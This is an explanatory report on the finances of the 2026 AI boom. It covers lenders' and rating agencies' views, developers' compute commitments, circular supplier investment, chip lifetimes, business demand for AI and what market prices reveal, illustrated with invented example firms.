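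Alphabet's guarantees carry less of this risk, because most of its income comes from elsewhere. It guarantees part of the rent that the start-up Fluidstack owes to TeraWulf, a data-centre operator, and received a stake in TeraWulf. But the lenders in that deal, like those behind many other projects, are also relying on Alphabet's cash flow.

### S&P's warning about Meta

On 30 October 2026 S&P changed its outlook on Meta's credit rating from stable to negative. It forecasts that Meta's free cash flow will be minus $39 billion in 2026 and minus $71 billion in 2027, and could stay negative beyond 2028, according to Tuoi Tre News' *S&P Global revises Meta's outlook to 'negative' on AI spending* (2026). S&P thinks Meta has fewer ways to earn money from AI than its peers. Meta disagrees and says it sees "significant product and business opportunities".

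S&P's negative outlook on Meta means that it may lower the company's rating within two years. Meta is rated AA-, the fourth-highest rating, and would still be a very safe borrower one step lower, as IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) explains. Its debt was 0.1 times its yearly earnings last year and could exceed a full year's earnings in 2027, though many healthy companies owe far more than that.

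S&P lowered its outlook on Meta partly because it is now less sure that Meta will cut back, as it had expected. It expects Meta's capital expenditure to rise from $140 billion this year to over $225 billion next year. That is worse for Meta's lenders, but it points to more compute in 2027. The lower outlook is evidence that the spending is getting harder to finance, but only weak evidence that it will soon fall.

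S&P lowered Oracle's rating earlier this year to BBB-, the lowest rating above "junk". Another cut would prevent some investors from buying Oracle's bonds, and Oracle needs their money to finish data centres for OpenAI. S&P also lowered its outlook on Broadcom from positive to stable, because a few big customers account for a growing share of its business.

Tobias Adrian, an adviser to the head of the International Monetary Fund, warned in an interview arranged by Goldman Sachs that damage to one AI company's profits could spread quickly through the industry because AI companies invest in one another. In the same interview, Mark Zandi, chief economist at the rating agency Moody's, said that AI could be the first part of the economy to get into trouble if interest rates stayed at their current level or higher for more than a quarter or two. Neither remark includes an estimate of how likely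 a crisis is.

Investors were still lending readily in the autumn. S&P's Li Chang told Yicai that corporate bond issuance had grown about 7% worldwide even excluding technology companies, so the cloud companies do not seem to be crowding out other borrowers yet.

### What the developers have promised to pay

At the latest count, Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion of this falls due before the end of 2030 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

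News reports also give lower totals. An earlier draft of the prospectus put spending with six partners at $518 billion or more. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a total of $542–567 billion. The differences seem to come mostly from later deals and from whether the total includes chip leases.

The September draft is the most useful for judging how much of its committed spending Anthropic could avoid. According to the draft, about 80% of the $518 billion is spending that Anthropic either cannot cancel or must pay regardless of usage. The terms below come from KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

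| Supplier | Commitment | How Anthropic could get out |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | $161.2 billion | Only if one side defaults |
| Google | $111.1 billion | It must pay for any shortfall in use |
| Amazon | $110 billion | It must pay for any shortfall in use |
| xAI | up to $84.5 billion | Mostly with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract |

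The remaining $20 billion or so is a supply deal with the chip designer AMD. Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $414 billion, almost exactly 80% of the earlier total. Their share may differ for the newer total of $900.9 billion.

Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX, which now includes xAI, $1.25 billion a month for three years. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the full value, but Anthropic can leave on ninety days' notice, so it could pay as little as about $3.75 billion. SpaceX can leave on the same terms, and it also needs chips to train its own models. Further deals have since raised the possible total with SpaceX to $120.5 billion. Of all Anthropic's compute, the SpaceX capacity is the easiest to drop in a crisis and to lose when chips are scarce.

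OpenAI's best-known spending figure, $750 billion through 2030, is a forecast. It was about $600 billion until July, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). A presentation that OpenAI prepared the same month gave $856 billion for "computing power and infrastructure". Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that this category may be broader, so part of the increase may reflect only a change in definition.

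The Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler instead added up OpenAI's known contracts and reached $614 billion by 2030. According to *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026), the largest are about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon, and some of that spending comes after 2030. Moerdler assumed that every project goes ahead on time. The $136 billion gap between his total and OpenAI's forecast is roughly what OpenAI could cut without breaking a contract.

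OpenAI's payments start only when a supplier delivers the capacity. Oracle has contracted to provide six gigawatts, most of which is still in development. A late data centre postpones OpenAI's payments but hurts Oracle, which has already borrowed to build it. Moerdler expects OpenAI's yearly payments to peak at $184 billion in 2031. OpenAI expects revenue of about $36 billion this year and $350 billion in 2030, so it could afford the peak if its revenue forecast is even roughly right. OpenAI has not had to disclose how much of these payments it could cancel.

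### How a one-year delay in revenue becomes a cash crisis

An invented developer, Bramble, had revenue of $80 million last year and has $200 million in the bank. It expects revenue to triple each year. Because suppliers need time to build, it signs contracts now for two years of compute, with each year's compute costing 75% of that year's expected revenue. Other costs are another 15%. Revenue then triples each year as expected, but the growth starts a year late.

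| $ million | Year 1, planned | Year 1, late | Year 2, planned | Year 2, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 240 | 80 | 720 | 240 |
| Contracted compute | 180 | 180 | 540 | 540 |
| Other costs | 36 | 36 | 108 | 108 |
| Cash flow | +24 | −136 | +72 | −408 |

Bramble has $64 million left after the first year and runs out of money within the first two months of the second. Laying off all its staff would not save it, because compute alone costs $300 million more than customers pay. But demand is still tripling each year, and third-year revenue would cover the contracts. If Bramble could cut its second-year costs, including compute, to first-year levels, its only loss would be the first year's $136 million, and it would survive comfortably.

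Dario Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring. If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not be able to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it thinks are possible.

If Bramble were similarly cautious, it might sign contracts as though revenue would only double each year. The same one-year delay would then cost it $112 million over the two years, which its savings would cover. But if revenue tripled on time, Bramble would have to turn customers away or rent extra chips at short notice. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals in the third quarter fit this pattern.

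A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic could meet its current commitments through 2030 even if its revenue stopped growing. At October's rate of $80 billion a year, revenue would total about $340 billion by the end of 2030. The contracts would cost $452 billion, and other cash costs, at the third-quarter rate, would add perhaps $75 billion. The gap of about $187 billion is less than the roughly $260 billion that Anthropic can draw on after its share sale. For the money to run out by the end of 2030, revenue would have to fall to around $63 billion a year, a little over a fifth below October's rate, and stay there.

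This calculation leaves out tax, interest and any new contracts, and it counts an unused credit line as money. It also ends before the other half of the obligations falls due. Such a drop in revenue is possible because customers can stop buying sooner than Anthropic can get out of its own commitments. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of the company's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. By June, customers had firmly committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

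Fixed contracts for computing make a developer more likely to go bankrupt after a bad year, but they also give its managers a reason to keep experiments running until it does. According to Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research. If Anthropic had to pay for those chips anyway, stopping the research would save only staff and other costs, unless it could rent the chips to someone else.

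### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Amazon promised in April to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion. In return, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. InterCapital, an investment firm, notes that $20 billion of the new money depends on milestones. Amazon also provides a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute and expires thirty months after Anthropic's stock-market listing, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Critics call such arrangements circular financing, because a supplier's money comes back to it as sales.

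Critics worry that these sales make demand look stronger than it is. Zitron writes that Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon have added over a trillion dollars to their order backlogs from Anthropic and OpenAI alone. Investors reward the suppliers for those orders, which makes it easier for the suppliers to fund the developers that placed them. In a downturn this would work in reverse, and suppliers would be least able to invest when developers most needed the money.

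Only part of the demand can be circular, because each supplier is investing less than Anthropic is due to spend with it. Amazon's $33 billion investment is 30% of the $110 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend with it. AMD will buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and expects to sell it more than $20 billion of computing, so AMD's investment could cover at most a quarter of those sales. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other investors.

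Anthropic's customers already pay enough to cover its compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, when its revenue was $17 billion. Some of that revenue is circular, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use Anthropic's models. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that two customers, whom Reuters did not name, provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. But even with 25% less revenue, Anthropic would have covered its third-quarter compute. Circular revenue is a stronger criticism of OpenAI, whose costs are far above its revenue and whose largest cloud supplier, Microsoft, owns 27% of it.

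Chips bought with circular financing still work, so the growth in compute they provide is real. But circular financing makes the funding less stable, because a single loss of confidence could reduce a supplier's share price, its investments and its customers' orders at the same time.

### How long a chip lasts

A company that buys $100 billion of chips and expects them to last six years records a cost of $16.7 billion a year. If it expects them to last three years, it records $33.3 billion a year. It pays the same cash either way, but the longer estimate raises its reported profits by $16.7 billion a year for the first three years. Critics suspect that companies choose long lifetimes for this reason and will have to record large losses later.

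They argue that an old chip can become worthless long before it breaks, because newer chips do far more work for the same electricity. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. This supports their argument, because it means that newer chips suit this work better than their raw speed suggests. Owners of chips that cannot keep up may lose their most valuable customers early.

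Defenders reply that an old chip only has to earn more than its electricity and upkeep, even if it can't match a new one, and that customers will rent almost any chip while supply is short. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said this year that supply met only about 70% of demand. Anthropic's willingness to pay far more for short-term compute suggests that chips were scarce in the third quarter. Nvidia has also promised to make up the difference if chips in several data centres lose too much value. The promise shows some confidence in how long the chips will last, though it also helps Nvidia sell them.

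Both sides could be right, because a chip's useful life depends on the market and is longer in a shortage than in a glut. After a crash, owners might write off half the recorded value of their chips and still keep them running, because they have already paid for the chips and the only remaining cost is electricity. Fewer new chips would also arrive to replace them. The stock of working compute would then shrink more slowly than its recorded value, and solvent developers could rent it cheaply for research.

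### Spending compared with chips

Higher chip prices do not seem to explain most of the rise in spending, because computing power has grown faster than spending. S&P's figures imply that capital expenditure is growing about 1.7-fold a year between 2025 and 2027. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Together, these figures suggest that computing power per dollar of capital expenditure has grown roughly 1.5-fold a year. The comparison is loose, because the years differ and capital expenditure also pays for land, buildings and, at Amazon, warehouses.

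Computing power is a better measure for judging progress than the number of chips, which can understate growth. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, around 65% more than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because newer models made up more of the total.

Estimates of how fast a developer's research compute is growing should not rely on its spending alone, because price differences distort the figures. Anthropic's spending on compute rose by almost 80%, from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third. Half of the third-quarter spending was on short-term rentals. Assuming these cost twice as much per chip as long contracts, the same compute would have cost about $7.5 billion at long-contract prices, so Anthropic's compute grew by only about a third. This estimate does not adjust for the reduced rate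 Anthropic paid for some of its second-quarter compute.

Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If the world's total stopped growing, these three could still double their compute by raising their share from a quarter to half, provided that they could outbid the present users. A richer rival might be able to do so even if a developer short of money could not.

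### Signs that strain has reached compute supply

Cancelled orders are the most obvious sign of financial strain, but they are easy to misread. If Huang is right that supply meets 70% of demand, customers could cancel 30% of their orders before Nvidia shipped fewer chips, because other buyers are waiting. Huang has a reason to emphasise the queue, but shipments are easy enough to track. The computing power sold has been growing by about 25% every three months, so even one quarter without growth would stand out. Two in a row, without a factory problem to explain them, would be strong evidence that financial strain was affecting the supply of compute.

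Data centres can be delayed even when plenty of money is available, so a delay is not by itself a sign of financial strain. Microsoft kept its free cash flow positive partly because it could not get capacity built as fast as it planned. Broadcom says that land, electricity and finished buildings will determine when its chips for OpenAI go into service. A site that has power and planning permission but has lost its lender is much more worrying. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* suggests asking how much of the capacity for 2027 and 2028 a developer has contracted, how much is under construction, and when it will have electricity. These questions need separate answers because contracted capacity can keep growing for months after construction has stopped.

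Rental prices should react sooner, because existing chips can be rented without waiting for a new building. If short-term compute became cheaper than compute under long contracts, that would suggest owners had chips they could not rent out. Moerdler expects specialist providers to suffer most when the shortage eases, because they have borrowed at high rates and need steady rental income to repay their loans. Developers with cash would benefit at first, because each dollar would buy more experiments. Progress would suffer later if low rents led owners not to order the next generation of chips.

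## Whether customers will keep paying

Investors can cover developers' losses for a few years, but they do so because they expect customers to pay more later. Whether the boom can cover its own costs therefore depends on how much the businesses and individuals who use AI spend on it.

Customer spending on AI has grown rapidly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. But revenue growth does not measure demand well. The price of AI is falling fast, so revenue can stall even while usage grows. Revenue can also rise because start-ups are spending their investors' money on AI, and that money could disappear in the same downturn that cuts off the developers' own funding.

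### How usage can rise fivefold while revenue stays flat

Developers mostly charge businesses by the token, a short piece of text, often only part of a word. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, processes 10 trillion tokens in a month at $1 per million, earning $10 million in revenue. A year later its customers use 50 trillion tokens a month, but competition has cut the price to 20 cents per million, so its monthly revenue is still $10 million.

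Whether this hurts Larkspur depends on its costs. At first it spent 60 cents serving each million tokens, or $6 million a month. If that cost also falls by 80%, Larkspur can serve five times the usage for the same $6 million. If better chips and methods only halve the cost, it spends $15 million a month serving customers and loses $5 million before paying for any research.

The prices customers actually pay have also fallen. Ramp, a company that handles card and bill payments for businesses, tracks what its American customers pay per token. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this price fell 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to 68 cents per million tokens. Usage had to rise by about 69% to keep revenue level. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports a further monthly fall of 21% in the autumn. Spending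 on tokens still rose in October, by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, which implies that usage grew by roughly 28% in a month.

These figures probably understate the developers' growth. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by about 7% a month between July and October. Ramp's data cover only American businesses and may miss AI that a company buys through its cloud bill.

The average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. That would be worse for AI progress than price cuts, because developers will find it harder to justify the next expensive training run if customers do not think the best models are worth paying for. The most capable models' share of tokens fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. Anthropic charges five times as much for its Fable model as for the mid-tier Sonnet, and at that ratio the shift would have lowered the average price by about 10%. But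 over roughly the same weeks, OpenAI's average price fell 38% and Anthropic's fell 22%, so price cuts seem to explain most of the decline.

Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, had blamed both causes in September. By December, in *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (2026), he was calling it a myth that the switch to cheap models explained falling spending. The most capable models account for 25% of a firm's AI spending after its first month of real use and 64% by the twenty-first month.

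### How many firms use AI, and how much

The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of firms about AI every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the results as a share of firms, while *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, also weights them by number of employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census results with a survey of individual workers. The Atlanta Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, surveyed business executives, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a figure for organisations. Ramp counts payments rather than survey responses.

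| Measure | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI, Census survey | December 2025 – May 2026 | 17–20% |
| The same survey, weighted by employees | November 2025 – January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Businesses on Ramp that pay for AI | October 2026 | 56.8% |
| Firms using AI, executives' answers | late 2025 | 78% |
| Surveyed organisations using AI | 2025 | 88% |

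Most of the variation comes from which firms are sampled and how they are weighted. Large firms use AI more than small ones, but small firms dominate a simple count. Ramp's figure is the only one that counts only firms that pay for AI, yet it is nearly three times the Census figure, so Ramp's customers must be unusually keen on AI.

The Census figures are the best for following a trend, but the series has a break in November 2025, when the Census Bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions" instead of in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the old question, the share of firms using AI had grown by 68% in a year. Under the new one, it has risen only from about 18% to just over 21% by the second quarter of 2026. The later figure comes from TechInformed's summary of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, which also found that firms had become good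 at predicting their own use. In 2023 they expected the share to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%. Their forecast at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose more than fivefold over those same months. New users cannot account for much of that growth, at least in the United States, so most of it must have come from existing customers spending more. Sacra's *Anthropic* supports this, reporting net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that last year's customers together now spend about nine times what they spent then. If that figure covers all customers, those who were already buying a year ago provided roughly three-quarters of third-quarter revenue.

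Existing customers' spending could keep growing if agents worked around the clock without supervision, but there is little sign of this so far. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use follows the working week, just as their card spending does. Sunday's share of token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Agents may still use many of these tokens, but employees seem to be starting the agents during office hours.

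### What customers get for their money

The executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey reported little effect from AI on productivity or employment so far. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 2.25% over the next three years and to reduce headcount by 1.2%.

Whether a gain of that size would justify the cost depends on how much a firm spends. If each employee produces $200,000 a year, a 2.25% gain is worth $4,500 per employee. In Ramp's October data, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee a month, or about $196 a year, so the gain would be worth more than twenty times the cost. A typical firm among the top 1% of spenders paid $10,200 per employee a month, or about $122,000 a year. To cover that cost, AI would have to raise output per employee by around 60%, unless the firm was reselling the AI as part of its own product. Some software companies may manage this, but the average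 executive expects a far smaller gain.

The return on AI is hard to measure directly in firm-level studies. Kharazian (2026), in *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, linked Ramp's payment records to workforce data for more than 21,000 American firms and found that firms adopting AI increased employment by 10%. This doesn't show whether AI raised their profits. Firms that were already doing well may also have been quicker to buy AI. Giving the tools to randomly chosen firms or teams first would address that second problem. The Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

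Success stories from companies that sell AI deserve less weight. PwC reportedly used Anthropic's model to cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, but PwC also sells the model to its clients.

### Who the heaviest spenders are

One per cent of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, according to Kharazian. Most of them are technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

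This concentration makes revenue fragile, because a fall in start-up funding would affect many of these customers at once. Anthropic would run out of cash by 2030 if its revenue fell a little over a fifth below October's rate and stayed there. If revenue is equally concentrated across all its customers, the top 1% could cause that fall with a lasting cut of just over a quarter in their spending.

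The top 1% have not made such a cut. Their spending per employee fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205 a month, and Kharazian treated this as a weakness in the case for AI investment. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* warned that the figure was volatile, since the group is small and many engineers take August off. The top 1% of the more than 70,000 businesses in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* would be only about 700 firms. By October, spending per employee was about 40% higher. It fell again in November, possibly because of Thanksgiving.

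Adoption also stalled a year earlier. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) found that the share of businesses paying for AI was flat at 45% in November 2025, but the share then rose by almost twelve percentage points over the next eleven months. A month or two of flat data is therefore weak evidence that demand has peaked.

Customer service is the best sign that spending is expanding beyond engineering. Its share of classified spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian doubts that customer service will bring the developers much profit, because a chatbot that answers routine questions can use a cheaper model.

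Zitron (2026) estimates in *Dead Money* that OpenAI and Anthropic account for 70–80% of all AI revenue and demand for compute, and that they received over $217 billion in nine months, mostly from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. He argues that the apparent demand for AI is therefore largely funded by these suppliers. This is a good reason for caution about the cloud companies' sales figures, but it is less persuasive about end customers, because Anthropic's customers already pay it more than it spends on compute.

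Anthropic appears to depend slightly less on its largest customers than it did earlier in 2026. By its own figures, the top five provided about 25% of revenue over the first nine months of the year but 21% in the third quarter. The company also estimates that 5–7% of its nine-month revenue came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. Enforcing those rules would cost it some of that revenue.

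### Are customers paying less than the service costs?

If prices are below cost, today's demand partly reflects a discount that investors are paying for. *Don't get used to cheap AI*, an Axios article written before Anthropic filed to go public, compared AI with Uber's early years, when venture capital paid for part of each ride. It argued that developers were losing money on complex queries and that some of the cheapest consumer subscriptions were the most heavily subsidised. Businesses also benefited from these subsidies, because 28% of corporate spending on OpenAI's chat products went through personal plans. The chief executive of the AI company Writer told Axios that developers would go public and then raise prices "because they have to".

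Flat-rate plans are the clearest example of a subsidy. Some subscribers ran automated agents that used ten to fifty times the compute their plans covered, according to RealClearMarkets' *AI's 'Horrible Economics' Aren't the Problem, But the Plumbing Might Be* (2026). On 4 April Anthropic moved such heavy use to usage-based billing.

But Anthropic's customers as a whole pay far more than they cost to serve. In the first half of 2026, serving them took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue. OpenAI's margin was much thinner, at an estimated 33% in late 2025, but it still suggests that OpenAI's investors are subsidising research rather than the cost of serving customers.

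Prices have not risen so far. OpenAI has cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% since launch, and Anthropic has also cut prices. Anthropic has been listed only since November, so it is too early to know whether public shareholders will push it to charge more.

### Open-weight models, low profits and value to users

A developer that raised prices might lose customers to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Moonshot released one, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and American providers such as Fireworks run it for customers who want their data to stay in the United States. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, built its own model on an earlier version of Kimi.

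Few businesses have switched to open models, which receive only 1% of AI spending on Ramp. That figure excludes models that firms run on their own machines. Kharazian compares open models to low-cost airlines, which hold down fares even on routes where most people fly with other airlines. If an open model can do a job for $2, and a developer's model saves the customer $1 by making fewer mistakes, the customer will pay the developer at most $3, however much the model cost to train. OpenAI's price cuts to Luna fit this explanation, since they made it cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models.

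Closed models also compete with one another. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp businesses rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October, and Kharazian expects it to put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. Lower prices could also hurt lenders. Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of bonds issued to build specialist AI data centres could be vulnerable if token prices fall.

Competition can reduce a developer's profit even if customers value AI as much as before. If a task is worth $50 to a customer and costs $5 to perform, a developer without rivals might charge $40 and make $35. Competition might then push the price down to $6, so the developer would make $1 and the customer would gain $44.

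Stanford HAI estimates that the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States, meaning the value users get beyond what they pay, reached $172 billion a year by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier. Most of the tools were free or nearly free. The estimate is almost five times the revenue OpenAI expects worldwide this year. It is rough because it depends on what people would have been willing to pay, but even if the true figure is half as large, users are getting far more from AI than they pay for it.

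A developer could therefore go bankrupt even if its customers value its product highly. Those customers would probably move to another developer, so demand for AI could continue after the company failed. But consumer surplus helps to pay for research only if some developer finds a way to charge for more of it. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, says she would like to charge business customers for completed work instead of tokens, which would tie prices more closely to what the work is worth. Rivals could still undercut OpenAI's price for a finished task.

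### Telling lasting demand from trial spending

Some of the spending in early 2026 was clearly driven by fashion. Companies ranked employees by how many tokens they used, and Nvidia's chief executive said that an engineer paid $500,000 a year should use $250,000 of tokens in that time. Amazon and Meta dropped their rankings in May. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's models in one month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). The story is second-hand and a bit hard to believe, since that sum would be about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter.

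Renewal rates would help to distinguish such spending from lasting demand. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes named customer retention and the length of contracts as the figures to look for in the prospectus. A company can have net revenue retention of 900% even after losing most of its customers, for example if ten customers each spend $1, nine leave and the tenth increases its spending to $90. The share of customers who stay, and the share of revenue that remains when increases are left out, would show whether this is happening.

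Firms keep increasing their spending on AI as they use it for longer, but at a slower pace. Kharazian finds that a typical firm's AI spending grows by an average of 23.6% a month in its first year and 6.8% a month by the eighteenth month. The slower rate would still more than double spending in a year. But these figures overstate growth if they leave out firms that stopped paying.

At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases from Anthropic, which is up from $10.8 billion in June but less than one quarter's revenue. Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* finds that the average contract grew from $39,000 in 2023 to $530,000 in 2025, but many of those contracts are with companies that build products on top of the developers' models.

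Customers' reactions to a price rise would be more informative than any of these, because a customer who pays more for the same service must value it. Anthropic's change to its flat-rate plans in April was effectively a large price rise for some heavy users. The change did no visible harm to Anthropic's total revenue, which grew 144% that quarter. But only Anthropic knows how many of those users began paying by usage and how many left. Customers who leave may simply move to a rival. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, shifted much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market.

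The most useful figure for judging how revenue would hold up in a crash is the share that comes from firms outside the AI sector that pay out of their own earnings. Anthropic's published totals do not include this figure. Ramp can already sort its customers by industry and by how they are funded, so it could track part of it. If start-up funding fell while AI spending by firms without venture capital kept growing, that would be strong evidence that customers find AI worth paying for with their own money.

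## What stock, bond and prediction markets reveal

Share and bond prices combine several guesses by investors, and most of these have little to do with what AI models can do. One is a guess about future sales, which affects prices long before the sales appear in any accounts. Commentators therefore often treat a sharp fall in AI shares as a sign that the technology is failing, but the fall may have other causes.

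### What each price is a bet on

A share gives its owner part of a company's future profits. Investors value a dollar due in ten years at less than a dollar today. If they expect a company to pay out *C*₁ next year, *C*₂ the year after and so on, and want a yearly return of *r*, the company is worth

*V* = *C*₁/(1 + *r*) + *C*₂/(1 + *r*)² + *C*₃/(1 + *r*)³ + …

The discount rate *r* is the interest rate on a safe bond plus a premium for risk. If the payments grow at a steady rate *g*, lower than *r*, the sum simplifies to *C*₁/(*r* − *g*).

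Suppose investors expect Larkspur, the invented developer, to pay out nothing for nine years, $100 million in the tenth year and 5% more each year after that. At a discount rate of 8%, Larkspur is worth $1.67 billion. If bond yields rise and investors want 9%, its value falls 31% to $1.15 billion, although nobody has changed their mind about its models, customers or profits. A company paying a steady $100 million a year from next year would lose only 11%. Larkspur loses more because all its payments are far off.

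Larkspur's value would also fall by 31% if investors kept the 8% rate but expected 31% less cash every year. The share price alone would not show whether the rate or the expected cash had changed. Bond yields help to separate the two, but the extra return investors require for risk cannot be observed directly.

| Price | Mainly a bet on | What can move it while capabilities stay the same |
|---|---|---|
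| Share in an AI developer | That company's profits | Interest rates, competition |
| Share in a chip maker | Sales of its chips | Rival chips, customers' access to loans |
| Company bond | Whether one borrower repays | Guarantees, lenders' appetite for risk |
| Inflation-linked government bond | Interest rates after inflation | Central-bank policy, government borrowing |
| Prediction-market contract | Whether one stated event happens | The question's wording, a shortage of traders |

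Share prices also leave out most of the benefit of a new technology, because competition passes it on to customers. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that they kept around 7% of the gain at first, and that their extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year.

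An innovator who captures 7% of a new method's value in the first year may capture only 2.2% of its value over time, because the innovator's profits shrink while the benefit to society continues. Suppose the method is worth $100 million a year to society, permanently, and the innovator earns $7 million in the first year and 20% less each year after that. Using the formula for steady growth and a discount rate of 9%, the innovator's profits are worth 7/(0.09 + 0.20), or $24 million, which is about 2.2% of the whole gain of 100/0.09, or $1.1 billion.

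Nordhaus's figure is an average for the whole economy, and AI developers may keep more of the gains because few companies can afford to compete with them. If competition cut their share of the gains from 4% to 2%, their profits would halve, while customers' share would rise from 96% to 98%. Developers' share prices could therefore collapse even as the technology became more useful.

### Why a bubble is hard to identify

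The economist Eugene Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Checking whether a price is irrational requires an estimate of the right price, and that estimate could be wrong. Suppose Larkspur trades at $1.9 billion. An analyst who discounts its payments at 8% values it at $1.67 billion and calls it overpriced, but another who uses 7.5% gets $2.09 billion and calls it cheap. A later fall in Larkspur's shares would not prove the first analyst right, because interest rates may have risen in the meantime.

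*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) examines what usually happens after a steep rise in share prices, which avoids the need to estimate fair value. It identifies 40 cases since 1928 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. The shares also had to have risen by at least 50% over five years, to exclude recoveries from a slump. In 21 of the 40 cases the industry crashed, which the paper defines as a fall of at least 40% within the next two years.

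| Industry's return above the market over two years | Chance of a crash in the next two |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

But Fama was partly right, since average returns after these rises roughly matched the market's because some industries kept climbing. Health-sector shares doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then gained more than 65% a year for three years. Even in the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices peaked an average of six months after the industry first met the test, rising another 30% in that time. An investor who correctly identified a bubble could still lose money by betting against it too early.

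Crashes were more likely when volatility had increased, when the share prices of newer companies had risen faster than those of older ones, and when companies were selling a lot of new shares. Anthropic's record share sale and the one Meta is planning fit the last warning sign. Sales growth did not help predict which American industries would crash.

The 40 cases provide less evidence than 40 independent ones would, because four are parts of the dot-com boom and several others come from 1929. Greenwood and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics and found a similar rise in crash risk in other countries. Their study gives good reason to take the possibility of a crash in AI shares seriously, but it measures only share prices, not what happened to the technologies after the crashes.

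Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, explain how share prices can rise and then fall even when investors are rational. In their model, nobody knows how productive a new technology will be, so the economy tries it on a small scale first. Failure at that scale would hardly affect investors' other income, so they accept a modest return for the risk. As good results arrive, shares in the companies using the technology rise. But the whole economy also becomes more likely to adopt it. A disappointment would then hurt wages and investments across the economy, so investors require a higher return, which pushes share prices down.

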